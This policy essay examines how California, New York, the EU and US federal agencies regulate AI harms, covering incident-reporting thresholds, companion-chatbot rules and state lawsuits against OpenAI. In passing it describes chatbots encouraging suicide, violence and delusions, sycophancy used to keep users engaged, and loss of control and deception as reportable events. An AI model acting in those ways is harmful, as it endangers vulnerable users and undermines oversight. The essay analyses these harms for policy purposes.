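
California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, even if no harm follows. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it published, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

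The fine would be small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. Only the state's attorney general can seek it.

Finding violations is harder when the evidence is inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the way California carries out the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

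Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names. If a summary covers only one or two incidents, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*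 describes how much of the original text legislators replaced with language from California's law. They also dropped a requirement for outside audits, which would have helped with verification.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and the same four kinds of incident, so it probably wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face either. The main difference is that developers must report faster, within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has happened or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People who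 have been harmed can't sue under the law themselves.

Illinois has also passed such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### California's law on companion chatbots

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a response to reports of chatbots harming young people. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law has no casualty threshold or minimum company size.

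The law requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must have procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to direct users to crisis helplines. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains that when an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break and repeat that it is not human at least every three hours. The operator must also take measures against sexually explicit images.

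California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by an operator's failure to comply sue, whereas SB 53 allows private lawsuits only by whistleblowers. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) puts the damages under SB 243 at $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. A family must show that the violation caused the injury. If a company had no procedure for suicidal users, that failure is easy to prove, but a court must still decide whether a helpline number would have made a difference.

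From July 2027 operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The main figure is the number of times the chatbot referred a user to a crisis service, and it could easily mislead. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts in a year. One chatbot recognises 9,000 of them and refers them to a helpline, while the other recognises and refers only 3,000. A reader of the reports might conclude that the second chatbot had fewer users in danger.

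An earlier draft would have avoided this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the draft required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to count how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them. With that count, readers could have worked out that the first chatbot responded to 90% of such users and the second to 30%.

### The European Union's two tests

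The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both large potential risks and individual harms. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find.

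The same developer must report serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. As in the OECD's definition, the AI system's contribution can be indirect. One death is enough, so the developer could have to report the death of a European teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot, even though California's SB 53 would not require a report.

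Shaffer Shane and colleagues give reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, and point out that an emergency response might need the information within hours or minutes. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank BISI's briefing on the report of the same name, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act begin.

| Law | What can require an incident report | Deadline | Status |
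|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A catastrophe; a death or injury after loss of control or a breach of a model's weights; certain deception outside tests | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same events | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | No reports of single incidents; a yearly count of crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
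| EU AI Act | One death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other harms | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 |

### Acting after people have been hurt

Authorities can also use older laws that weren't written for AI. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI. The commission used its power to demand information for a study, which doesn't require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry needs very little proof to begin and could obtain records that outside researchers can't see.

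A lawsuit requires more proof. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it too. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints are therefore better evidence of political support for one legal argument than of eight separate investigations reaching the same result.

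The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The complaints describe chatbots that encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice or poor tax advice. The states also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They argue that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion were ways of keeping users engaged, and had made much the same argument about social media. In August, Meta had settled with the states over teenagers' use of its platforms.

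This approach avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation that private lawsuits face. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. A state that sues over misleading claims usually has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive consumers, and many states can win without proving that any particular person was harmed. Records of dangerous replies would be strong evidence in such a case even if nobody could tell what the replies had caused.

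This is also why the states could cite injured users and the break-in at Hugging Face in the same complaints. Both appear to contradict OpenAI's assurances of safety. But the break-in is weak evidence about the ChatGPT families use. It is much more relevant to Iowa's complaint, which includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### What government institutes look for

Government institutes also set priorities by choosing what to test. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to focus on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

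The new remit covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which are among the best-documented harms from AI, though critics might see it as another case of future risks displacing present ones. It separates crime and national security from civil rights, so it covers a pensioner who loses savings to a cloned voice but not an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system.

The United States made a similar change that June, when it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A focus on demonstrable risks favours dangers that testers can show in a laboratory before anyone is harmed.

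The American government has since gone further. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose that month's restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis on the legal website Lawfare in October 2026 called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much proof of danger would stop a release.

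In a month, reviewers can test whether a model can break into a computer network, but they can't observe effects that build up over months of conversation, such as those the family of Mathias Habib alleges. A review before release will therefore favour risks that adversarial tests can reveal, unless the government also requires companies to report what happens afterwards.

Congress may take up these questions when Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. In November, Dario Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. The wait would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President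 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

The federal government and the states also disagree about who should make the rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, describes New York's 72-hour deadline as another difference between state laws at a time when the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace them. A federal law that overrode state laws but copied SB 53's definitions would apply the gaps in those definitions nationwide.

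### Harms that fall below the thresholds

The largest gap is moderate harms to many people. Suppose 300,000 people each lose $4,000 to scammers who use the same AI model. Their losses total $1.2 billion, above California's threshold, but no single incident costs more than $4,000, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover them. Likewise, 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations would not count as one incident with 60 deaths. A cyberattack that injured 40 people and cost $900 million would fall below the thresholds for both injuries and cost, though the developer might still have to report it if it had lost control of the model.

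Other laws can cover harms that an AI law leaves out. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that governments should concentrate on the effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can always turn to open models.

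Those laws may punish an offender or remove an image, but they don't show how often a particular AI system is involved. Neither does SB 53, which includes several measures that Casper and colleagues recommended, such as risk assessments, security practices and whistleblower protection, but not regular reports on how people use a model and what effects it has.

Drug regulators collect reports of harm without waiting for proof of cause. American drug makers have 15 days to report any serious and unexpected reaction they learn of, even if they don't believe the drug caused it. Regulators then look for patterns across thousands of reports. AI regulators could similarly require chatbot companies to report deaths, hospital admissions and serious financial losses, along with their number of users.

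A system for reporting chatbot harms would be harder to run than the one for drug reactions. Doctors report many drug reactions, whereas an AI company often has no way of knowing what happened to a user who stopped writing. Finding out would require it to identify people who had confided in a chatbot partly because they thought nobody would know. Many reports would also concern people whom the chatbot had not harmed. A legislature would have to decide how much of users' privacy to give up for a more accurate count, and who outside the company could see it.
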